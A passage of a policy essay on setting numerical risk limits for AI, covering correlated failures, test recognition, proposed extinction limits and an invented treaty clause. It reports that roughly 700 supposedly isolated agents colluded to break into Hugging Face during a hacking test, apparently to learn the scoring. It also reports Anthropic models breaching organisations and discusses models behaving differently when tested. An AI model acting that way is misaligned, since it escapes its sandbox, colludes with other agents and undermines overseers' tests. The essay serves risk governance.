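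The combined risk of all listed scenarios is a lower bound on the total risk, but parties that want to relax a restriction need an upper bound. Suppose analysts find 20 ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, each with a yearly probability of one in 10 million, for a total of one in 500,000. If the routes they missed have a combined yearly probability of one in 10,000, the true risk is about 50 times as high as their estimate, and the analysts could not tell this from their results.

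Reactor analysts have the same problem in a milder form, because severe reactor accidents share a common stage, core damage, and AI catastrophes have no known equivalent. The lists of AI scenarios are also much less complete than they could be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

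### Copies that fail together

Copies of one AI model share almost everything, so assuming that they fail independently is even less safe than assuming the same of two pumps in one room.

An incident in July 2026 showed how large the effect can be. During a test of their hacking abilities, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

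Suppose analysts had assumed before the test that each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of joining such an attack. They would have expected about 12 to take part, and the chance of 40 or more would have been below one in a billion. 700 agents could have joined independently if each had a 58% chance of doing so, but the messages make this explanation implausible because the agents could influence one another. A risk model that treated the agents as independent trials would have been wrong about how many would act together, which is the number most relevant to the damage.

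### Tests that a model recognises

AI systems can also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the test was scored. Agents that pay attention to scoring may behave better or worse in a test than in ordinary use, and here they behaved worse.

If a system completes 10,000 test runs without a dangerous action, the formula from aircraft testing gives 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous actions is below about three in 10,000 runs. But if the system recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 1,000 runs provide information about its behaviour outside testing, and the bound rises to about three in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the results provide no bound.

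Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI developers for relying too heavily on such tests in their safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Developers currently argue mostly that a finished model is safe because they found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues want evidence from the whole of development, as the FAA does for aircraft software, and want developers to keep collecting it until they retire the system. The argument would then depend less on a model behaving honestly during its final tests.

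Turning a failure rate per test run into a yearly risk of catastrophe also requires knowing how often the system is used, how many failures monitoring stops, and how likely the rest are to grow into catastrophes. In an invented example, a system takes a dangerous action once in 10,000 runs, and people use it a billion times a year. That makes 100,000 dangerous actions, of which 100 remain if monitoring stops 99.9%. If each of these has a one in 1,000 chance of growing into a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 10%. If the chance is one in 10 million, the yearly risk is one in 100,000. Tests can measure the failure rate well, but nobody has data on the chance that a dangerous action grows into a catastrophe, which changes the yearly risk in this example by a factor of 10,000.

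### The 2026 incidents as near-accidents

Nuclear regulators faced a similar shortage of data, so they studied near-accidents. Since 1979, the NRC has examined safety problems at American plants and calculated how likely each one was to lead to core damage. It calls an event a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million. Suppose 1,000 reactor-years produce ten precursors, each with a one in 1,000 chance of core damage. The expected number of core damage accidents is 0.01, or one per 100,000 reactor-years, even though none has happened.

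The AI incidents of 2026 seem suited to the same treatment. They include the break-in at Hugging Face and breaches of three organisations by Anthropic's models during wrongly configured tests, which the company disclosed in July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

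To use these incidents as the NRC uses precursors, analysts would need the probability that each could have become a catastrophe. For a reactor, NRC analysts take the event tree, mark the safety systems that failed, and calculate the chance that the remaining ones would have failed too. There is no accepted event tree leading from a break-in at one company to a catastrophe. One analyst might put the chance at one in 100 and another at one in 10 million, so their risk estimates would differ by a factor of 100,000.

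They would also need a count of incidents and a measure of exposure, such as hours of operation. The Hugging Face break-in could be counted as one event or 700, just as Fukushima could be counted as one accident or three. The number of known incidents depends on how carefully companies look for them and what they disclose, so a more honest company may appear more dangerous. The agents at OpenAI were taking part in a hacking test, so they were more likely than a letter-writing assistant to attack something.

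The incidents are still good evidence against very low estimates of how often AI systems break out of a test and into another organisation. Suppose five leading companies each expected this to happen with one of their systems no more than once in 100 years. If these failures were independent, the chance of it happening at two or more of the companies in the same year would be about one in 1,000, yet it happened at two in 2026. A government could reasonably reject any risk model that still assumed such a low rate, even though nobody can calculate the risk of a catastrophe from the same incidents.

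### When the argument itself is wrong

A very low estimate also depends on the argument behind it being sound. The philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their main example. The full probability of a disaster has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

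Suppose a safety analysis puts the risk of harm at one in 100 million, but its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the chance of harm is one in 100. The possibility of error therefore adds a risk of one in 100,000, which is 1,000 times the claimed risk. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total risk, because almost all of it comes from this possibility.

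The size of this correction depends on how dangerous people would think the technology was without the safety argument. Suppose the limit is one in a million a year, and the two groups studied by Rosenberg and colleagues fall back on their own risk estimates if a safety argument fails. Those estimates are about one in 340 a year for the concerned group and one in 63,000 for the sceptics. The sceptics could then accept an argument with up to a 6% chance of being wrong, while the concerned group would want that chance to be below about one in 3,000. The two groups could therefore agree on how likely an argument is to be wrong and still disagree about whether to accept it.

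A second, independent safety argument can help, but two arguments from the same company may rely on the same tests or the same assumption that its agents are isolated, so a single mistake could undermine both.

### Which harms analysts can bound

Analysts can put useful bounds on harms that are frequent and leave records. For ransomware, they can check their models against ransom payments and insurance claims, and correct the models every year. They can do the same for ordinary errors in a widely used AI system. If reviewers check 10 million uses of one version and find no serious failure, its rate of serious failure in similar use is very probably below about 3 in 10 million.

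The laboratory trial showed that AI's effect on people's skills can also be measured, but the results soon go out of date. A trial of mid-2025 models cannot set an upper limit on what people could do with help from late-2026 models.

The historical record is too short to give a precise estimate of the risk of large human-caused epidemics. Even if there had been none in the past 80 years, which is disputed, this would show only that the rate is below about 4% a year. That is not enough to distinguish a risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%, so the estimates depend on expert judgement about the steps involved.

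Analysts cannot currently put a meaningful upper bound on the risk that AI systems escape human control, or on the risk of entirely new kinds of attack. Such a bound would have to come from barriers that hold whatever the system tries to do, unlike the isolation of OpenAI's agents in July. Making it physically impossible for the system to reach other computers would be one such barrier.

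## Numerical limits proposed for AI, and a treaty clause worked through

Analysts cannot yet put an upper bound on the risk that AI systems escape human control, but a few people have proposed how low that risk should be, or how companies should calculate it. Governments and AI companies have promised to set their own limits, mostly without stating a probability.

### Russell's extinction limit

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, bases his limit for extinction risk on nuclear power. He argues in Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) that if people accept a one in 10 million yearly chance of a meltdown, an acceptable yearly chance of human extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

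His meltdown figure is ten times stricter than the lowest national limits on core damage in Gordon and colleagues' survey, and closer to what manufacturers claim for their newest designs. The figure also varies between reports of his views. The columnist Tanit Koch puts his meltdown limit at one in a million and his extinction limit at one in 100 million.

Russell's step from meltdown to extinction is also a judgement. He treats extinction as 10 to 100 times less tolerable than a meltdown, although most meltdowns would kill few people or none. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, as in the extension of Britain's societal criterion, it would be far lower than his. If he had applied the same step to the NRC's benchmark, his limit would be a thousand times higher. The comparison with asteroids, which Koch mentions in passing, is a better argument for his number. People could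 reasonably insist that a technology add no more to the risk of extinction than nature does.

Russell has given different multiples for how far the present risk exceeds his limit. In the 2025 interview, he called AI systems 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. The lower figure implies an extinction risk of one in 1,000 a year, or about 10% over a century. In New Delhi a few months later, he cited public estimates of 10% to 20% from companies and private ones of 60% to 70% from engineers, and said that developers were "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). With a limit of one in 100 million a year, that factor implies a 10% to 50% risk in a single year, but people usually give such percentages for a longer period or without specifying one. His conclusion that the risk exceeds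 his limit still holds, because even the sceptics' estimate in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, about one in 63,000 a year, is some 1,600 times that limit.

Russell wants developers to prove they meet the limit before they release a system. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he argues for a barrier rather than a mere slowdown. A company could cross it only after demonstrating the necessary safety properties, as aircraft makers must. But he concedes in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) that "safe" is hard to define for AI, though fairly easy to define for an aircraft. Developers could not prove from experience that they meet the limit, since that would take 300 million years without an extinction, so the proof would have to come from the system's design. Russell says the industry is not following the narrow technical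 path he thinks could lead to safe superintelligence.

### Tegmark's Compton constant

In May 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, called on AI companies to calculate the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent system, but he did not propose a limit. He named this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of an explosion destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, denied in 1976 that there had ever been such a probability, because in his view the laws of physics ruled the disaster out.

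Tegmark and three colleagues attempted a calculation for AI in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They studied games in which a weaker, trusted AI supervises a stronger one, for example by judging a debate or looking for hidden flaws in code. They measured skill with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about ten games in eleven. They then calculated how often a chain of supervisors would succeed if each oversaw a somewhat stronger system. For a total gap of 400 points, the calculated success rate was between 9% and 52%, depending on the game.

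Other researchers can repeat these games, which is an advantage over asking people for their opinions. But nobody has measured how often the kind of failure that loses a game would lead to losing control of the world. The games are also much better at showing that supervision is unreliable than at showing that it is safe. To show a failure rate below Compton's three in a million, researchers would need a million rounds without a failure.

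### What companies and the EU have committed to

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could base these thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. That month, 27 countries and the European Union announced that they would define thresholds before the next summit, in Paris, but that summit ended in February 2025 without any thresholds.

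*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies that 12 companies had published. Several of the policies specify an amount of harm, but none pairs it with a probability that the company would accept. On setting a risk tolerance, Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%.

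| Source | Harm | Tolerated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion a year |
| Tegmark | Loss of control over superintelligence | None proposed |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | None |
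| Meta | A list of outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from scams | None |

Companies are more willing to put numbers on capabilities. One of OpenAI's thresholds is an AI system that speeds up AI research enough for a new generation of models to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Stelling and colleagues found no company with a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a success rate below 1% for attempts to get around them.

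These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. The standard is also demanding, because the team took it from SaferAI's own proposal, which borrows from nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic has since replaced the policy the team assessed. Even so, 12 documents contain no probabilities, regardless of how they are scored. Companies have a legal reason for caution, since California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

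Stelling and colleagues also criticise clauses that measure a company's risk relative to its competitors. The version of Anthropic's policy they assessed let the company lower its safeguards if a rival had already developed the same dangerous capability without such safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. If every company reasons this way, they can all lower their safeguards to the level of the least careful one.

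The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has a firmer rule. Under the final text of July 2025, signatories may develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks (roughly, large-scale risks from the most capable models) to be acceptable. For each risk, they normally define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, and they may add risk estimates. They must also leave a safety margin for mistakes in the assessment and for safeguards that work less well than expected. The Code does not set a tolerable probability, so a company can choose its own thresholds as long as it justifies them in the framework it submits to the EU's AI Office.

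### Who should choose the limit

Koessler and colleagues give the most developed advice on using such numbers. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. They consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision, but would rely more on risk thresholds if the estimates improved.

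Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set the limits, but warn that copying another industry's limits will not settle what those for AI should be. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the tolerable yearly frequency ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. Maritime regulators instead calculated how much benefit is needed to outweigh each expected death, using aviation as a model and company revenue as the measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

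Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to AI companies and AI safety organisations choosing the limits at all. They rely on Chauncey Starr, who thought a technologist's job in a democracy ends with estimating the risk. He saw experts also deciding how much risk to accept as a sign of an autocratic society. Khlaaf and Myers West focus mainly on military AI, where they think talk of an arms race and speculative existential risks has become an excuse for weaker safety standards.

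They are right to separate estimating a risk from accepting it, but they make the history sound more democratic than it was. They credit American safety thresholds largely to broad deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. The core damage figure came from an advisory committee and a trade association, and appointed commissioners adopted it. An international agreement would have the further problem that some parties may not be democracies. Still, governments could fix the limit before a separate panel produces an estimate. Koessler and colleagues favour fixing limits in advance because a company that already knows its estimate has a strong incentive to call it acceptable.

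### A clause to test

Suppose that a treaty limits the computation used to train AI systems and contains this invented clause:

> The limit on training computation doubles once the Risk Panel estimates that the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe under the higher limit is below one in 10,000. If a later estimate is one in 10,000 or more, the former limit applies again.

The clause needs a more precise definition of harm than "AI catastrophe". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as the product of a hazard, the value exposed to it and how vulnerable that value is. He objects that the phrase in his title doesn't specify what else is as bad as extinction, and that "AI" is hardly a precise hazard. The parties could borrow LEAP's definition, the death of more than 10% of people within five years, because forecasters have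 already used it. They would need a second definition for a permanent loss of human control.

The clause also needs a rule for deciding which harms count as caused by AI. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking whether the harm would have happened without the AI model, and perhaps counting only direct effects. A pandemic that terrorists create with a chatbot's help would then count, while deaths from poverty after mass unemployment would not. It is less clear whether a war between two countries racing to build more powerful AI would count.

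Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. These levels have to add up to a tolerable total. American regulators used to limit the risk from each of three rocket launch dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million. They then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the previous total of 90 in a million.

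**The period.** Koessler and colleagues point out that a 12-month period fits the business cycle, but that developing a biological weapon may take several years. Suppose that doubling the training limit causes no harm for seven years and then brings a 2% chance of catastrophe in the eighth. A panel that looks only one year ahead would approve the change and notice the danger when it was nearly too late. The clause should instead limit the average annual risk over the ten years after the decision. The 2% risk would then average one in 500 a year, which is still too high, so the training limit would stay where it is.

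**The limit.** The clause uses one in 10,000 a year only because the figure is familiar from nuclear power. It is at least 10,000 times as high as Russell's limit for extinction. The restriction would still stay in place today if the panel gave the same answers as LEAP's, whose median estimates, spread evenly to 2100, are about one in 3,000 a year for superforecasters and about one in 1,400 for experts.

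A much stricter limit, such as one in 100 million, might never be met. If the treaty uses the average answer of a 20-member panel, a single answer above one in 5 million raises the average above that limit, whatever the others answer.

**The confidence required.** The panel will be unsure of its figure. The middle 90% of results from SaferAI's ransomware model covered a 200-fold range. If the panel's uncertainty is as wide and follows a lognormal distribution, the clause could mean any of the following.

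| What must be below 1 in 10,000 | Median estimate needed |
|---|---|
| The median | Below 1 in 10,000 |
| The mean | Below about 1 in 37,000 |
| The 95th percentile | Below about 1 in 140,000 |

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises leaving an adequate margin of safety for uncertain estimates and aiming for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", but doesn't say how large the margin should be. In this example, requiring 95% confidence instead of a favourable median makes the clause 14 times as strict, a bigger change than most negotiators would expect from a few words.

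The treaty has to specify who estimates the risk. Companies know their systems best, but they also have the most to gain from a low estimate. Governments have intelligence about who might misuse those systems and how vulnerable their own societies are. A panel would need information from both and members whose careers don't depend on either. The treaty also has to specify who appoints the members, and how much this matters depends on how the treaty combines their estimates.

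### How to combine the estimates

Suppose the panel's three members put the yearly risk at one in 100 million, 5 in 100,000 and 5 in 100. The median is the middle answer. The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by three. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product, which amounts to averaging the number of zeros.

| Rule | Combined estimate | Below 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 20,000 | Yes |
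| Geometric mean | About 1 in 34,000 | Yes |
| Arithmetic mean | About 1 in 60 | No |

The training limit doubles under two of the rules for combining the panel's estimates. Under the arithmetic mean, the risk is about 170 times too high, almost entirely because of one panelist's estimate. The choice of rule can therefore change the outcome even when the estimates stay the same, so the clause has to specify the rule.

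Each rule can also be abused. With the geometric mean, the most optimistic member can lower the result without limit. If that member answers one in a trillion instead of one in 100 million, the combined estimate falls to about one in 740,000, and an answer of zero makes it zero whatever the others answer. With the arithmetic mean, a single pessimist can block the change by answering just over 3 in 10,000. The median resists extreme answers, but the choice of who sits on the panel then determines the result.

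For example, suppose a panel has nine members, each holding one of the two views in Rosenberg and colleagues' study. Sceptics put the annual risk at one in 63,000, and concerned members put it at one in 340.

| Sceptics on the panel | Median | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 9 | 1 in 340 | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 610 |
| 5 of 9 | 1 in 63,000 | 1 in 6,200 | 1 in 760 |
| 6 of 9 | 1 in 63,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
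| 8 of 9 | 1 in 63,000 | 1 in 35,000 | 1 in 2,900 |

Replacing one concerned member with a sceptic lowers the median by a factor of 185 and lifts the restriction. The geometric mean meets the limit once there are six sceptics, but the arithmetic mean exceeds it even with eight, so a single concerned member can keep the restriction in place.

Some evidence supports methods close to the geometric mean. In 2014, the statistician Ville Satopää and colleagues combined more than 1,300 people's forecasts of 69 geopolitical events and got better results from a method based on the logarithm of the odds than from several common alternatives, including a plain average. But those forecasts could be scored within months, so the results are little evidence of how to combine estimates of 1 in 100 million and 5 in 100 for an event that has never happened.

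For a safety limit, the arithmetic mean is easier to defend. If the parties cannot tell which of the three members is right and give each a one in three chance, the risk they face is the arithmetic mean of the three answers. The NRC also uses the arithmetic mean for its safety goals. The drawback is that it gives each member a veto. The treaty could limit this by requiring members to publish their reasoning and letting the parties replace anyone who cannot support an answer. Replacing a careless member would be reasonable, but governments could use the same power to remove an honest one.

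### Restoring the restriction

The last sentence of the invented clause would cause trouble whenever the estimate is close to the risk limit. Suppose the true risk never changes and each year's estimate has a one in three chance of landing above one in 10,000 by chance. The training limit would then change in 44% of years. Companies could not plan around this, and governments would soon stop obeying the clause.

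Engineers often solve this problem with two thresholds, as in a thermostat. The training limit might double after two consecutive risk estimates below one in 10,000 and return to its old level only after a single estimate above one in 5,000. If an estimate that high has a 5% chance of occurring by error each year, it would happen about once in 20 years. However, the parties would have to accept a risk of up to one in 5,000, twice what they were willing to accept when they relaxed the rule. They could avoid this by lowering the first threshold to one in 20,000 and restoring the old limit after an estimate above one in 10,000.

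The return should also be automatic. If it needs a vote, the countries whose companies have just invested in larger training runs can block it, much as opponents of whaling have kept the moratorium in place. An automatic rule can stop the next large training run, but people may already have copied the models from earlier ones. The treaty could require developers to keep the models from these runs on monitored computers until the panel has made several more estimates. Without a safeguard like this, the parties should treat a doubling as permanent and set the limit accordingly.

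### Four ways to use the number

The clause makes the panel's estimate the sole trigger for lifting the restriction. This is attractive because everyone knows in advance what will end the restriction, and a government that dislikes AI for other reasons cannot keep changing the requirement. Koessler and colleagues add that a fixed limit helps ensure that people act on a risk estimate once they have it.

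It also creates the strongest incentive to produce low estimates. If the honest figure is one in 8,000, an estimator need only lower it by a little over 20% to get below one in 10,000. No reviewer could detect a bias that small when sincere answers differ by a factor of millions. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of a risk model to different assessors, so that one estimates how AI helps terrorists acquire a pathogen and another how it helps them release it. This makes deliberate manipulation harder, but it does not help much if everyone's estimates are biased in the same direction. If six assessors each go 4% too low, the combined estimate is 22% too low. People who want the restriction to continue have the opposite incentive, and on present evidence their bias would be just as hard to detect.

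It would be safer to use the limit as a ceiling that can only block relaxation. The parties could not relax the restriction while the estimated risk was above the limit, and they would also have to meet other conditions, such as passed tests, working inspections and a political vote. Someone who dishonestly understated the risk would then remove only one of several obstacles. The NRC treats plant changes similarly, since a favourable calculation is never enough by itself. A ceiling also suits the present state of knowledge, because people whose estimates differ by a factor of 100 may still agree that the risk is too high.

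The objection is that the errors now all favor keeping the restriction. A panel that is too pessimistic can keep it in place for decades, and if Bostrom is right about what superintelligence could do for medicine, many people would die waiting. Companies would still press for low risk estimates, because an estimate above the ceiling would block a larger training run. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much worse one thinks a catastrophe is than a long delay, and estimating the risk cannot settle that question.

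Koessler and colleagues mainly recommend using the numerical limit as a basis for surrogate measures. Suppose the panel estimates that a certain biological capability, available to everyone without safeguards, would bring a one in 500 yearly chance of catastrophe. To bring that down to one in 10,000, safeguards have to cut the risk by a factor of 20, so they must stop 95% of the dangerous uses if all of these are equally likely to succeed. Inspectors can then test the safeguards without having to estimate the probability of catastrophe. The parties argue about probabilities once, when they write the standard, rather than each time a company wants to train a model.

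But the 95% requirement is only as reliable as the estimate behind it. If the right figure is one in 50, safeguards have to stop 99.5%, and a system that passes the test at 95% carries ten times the permitted risk. People who never saw the original estimate may miss this because the test result looks precise. A capability threshold can identify the systems that need control, but it is a poor way on its own to decide when the control may end, because AI capabilities keep growing. For that decision, the parties need measures of things that improve over time, such as safeguards, monitoring and defences against pandemics and cyberattacks.

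Finally, the estimate could be one **input to an expert body** that also considers test results, incidents and the quality of the estimate itself. This makes the best use of weak evidence. A body that receives estimates of one in 100 million, 5 in 100,000 and 5 in 100 can ask why they differ, order a study of the step its members disagree about, and wait before deciding, rather than average the numbers. Koessler and colleagues favour this kind of role for risk thresholds until the estimates improve.

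Discretion lets the body's members decide what they want first and use the number to justify it afterwards, which a fixed limit was meant to prevent. The public may also learn little about such decisions, as the American reviews of virus research showed. Discretion would also give technical experts the authority that Khlaaf and Myers West want to reserve for democratic institutions. The parties could reduce these problems by having the body publish every estimate, explain in writing any recommendation to relax a restriction while the estimate is above the limit, and leave the final decision to governments. Rival governments may still prefer a fixed limit, even a crude one, if they expect the other side to control the body.
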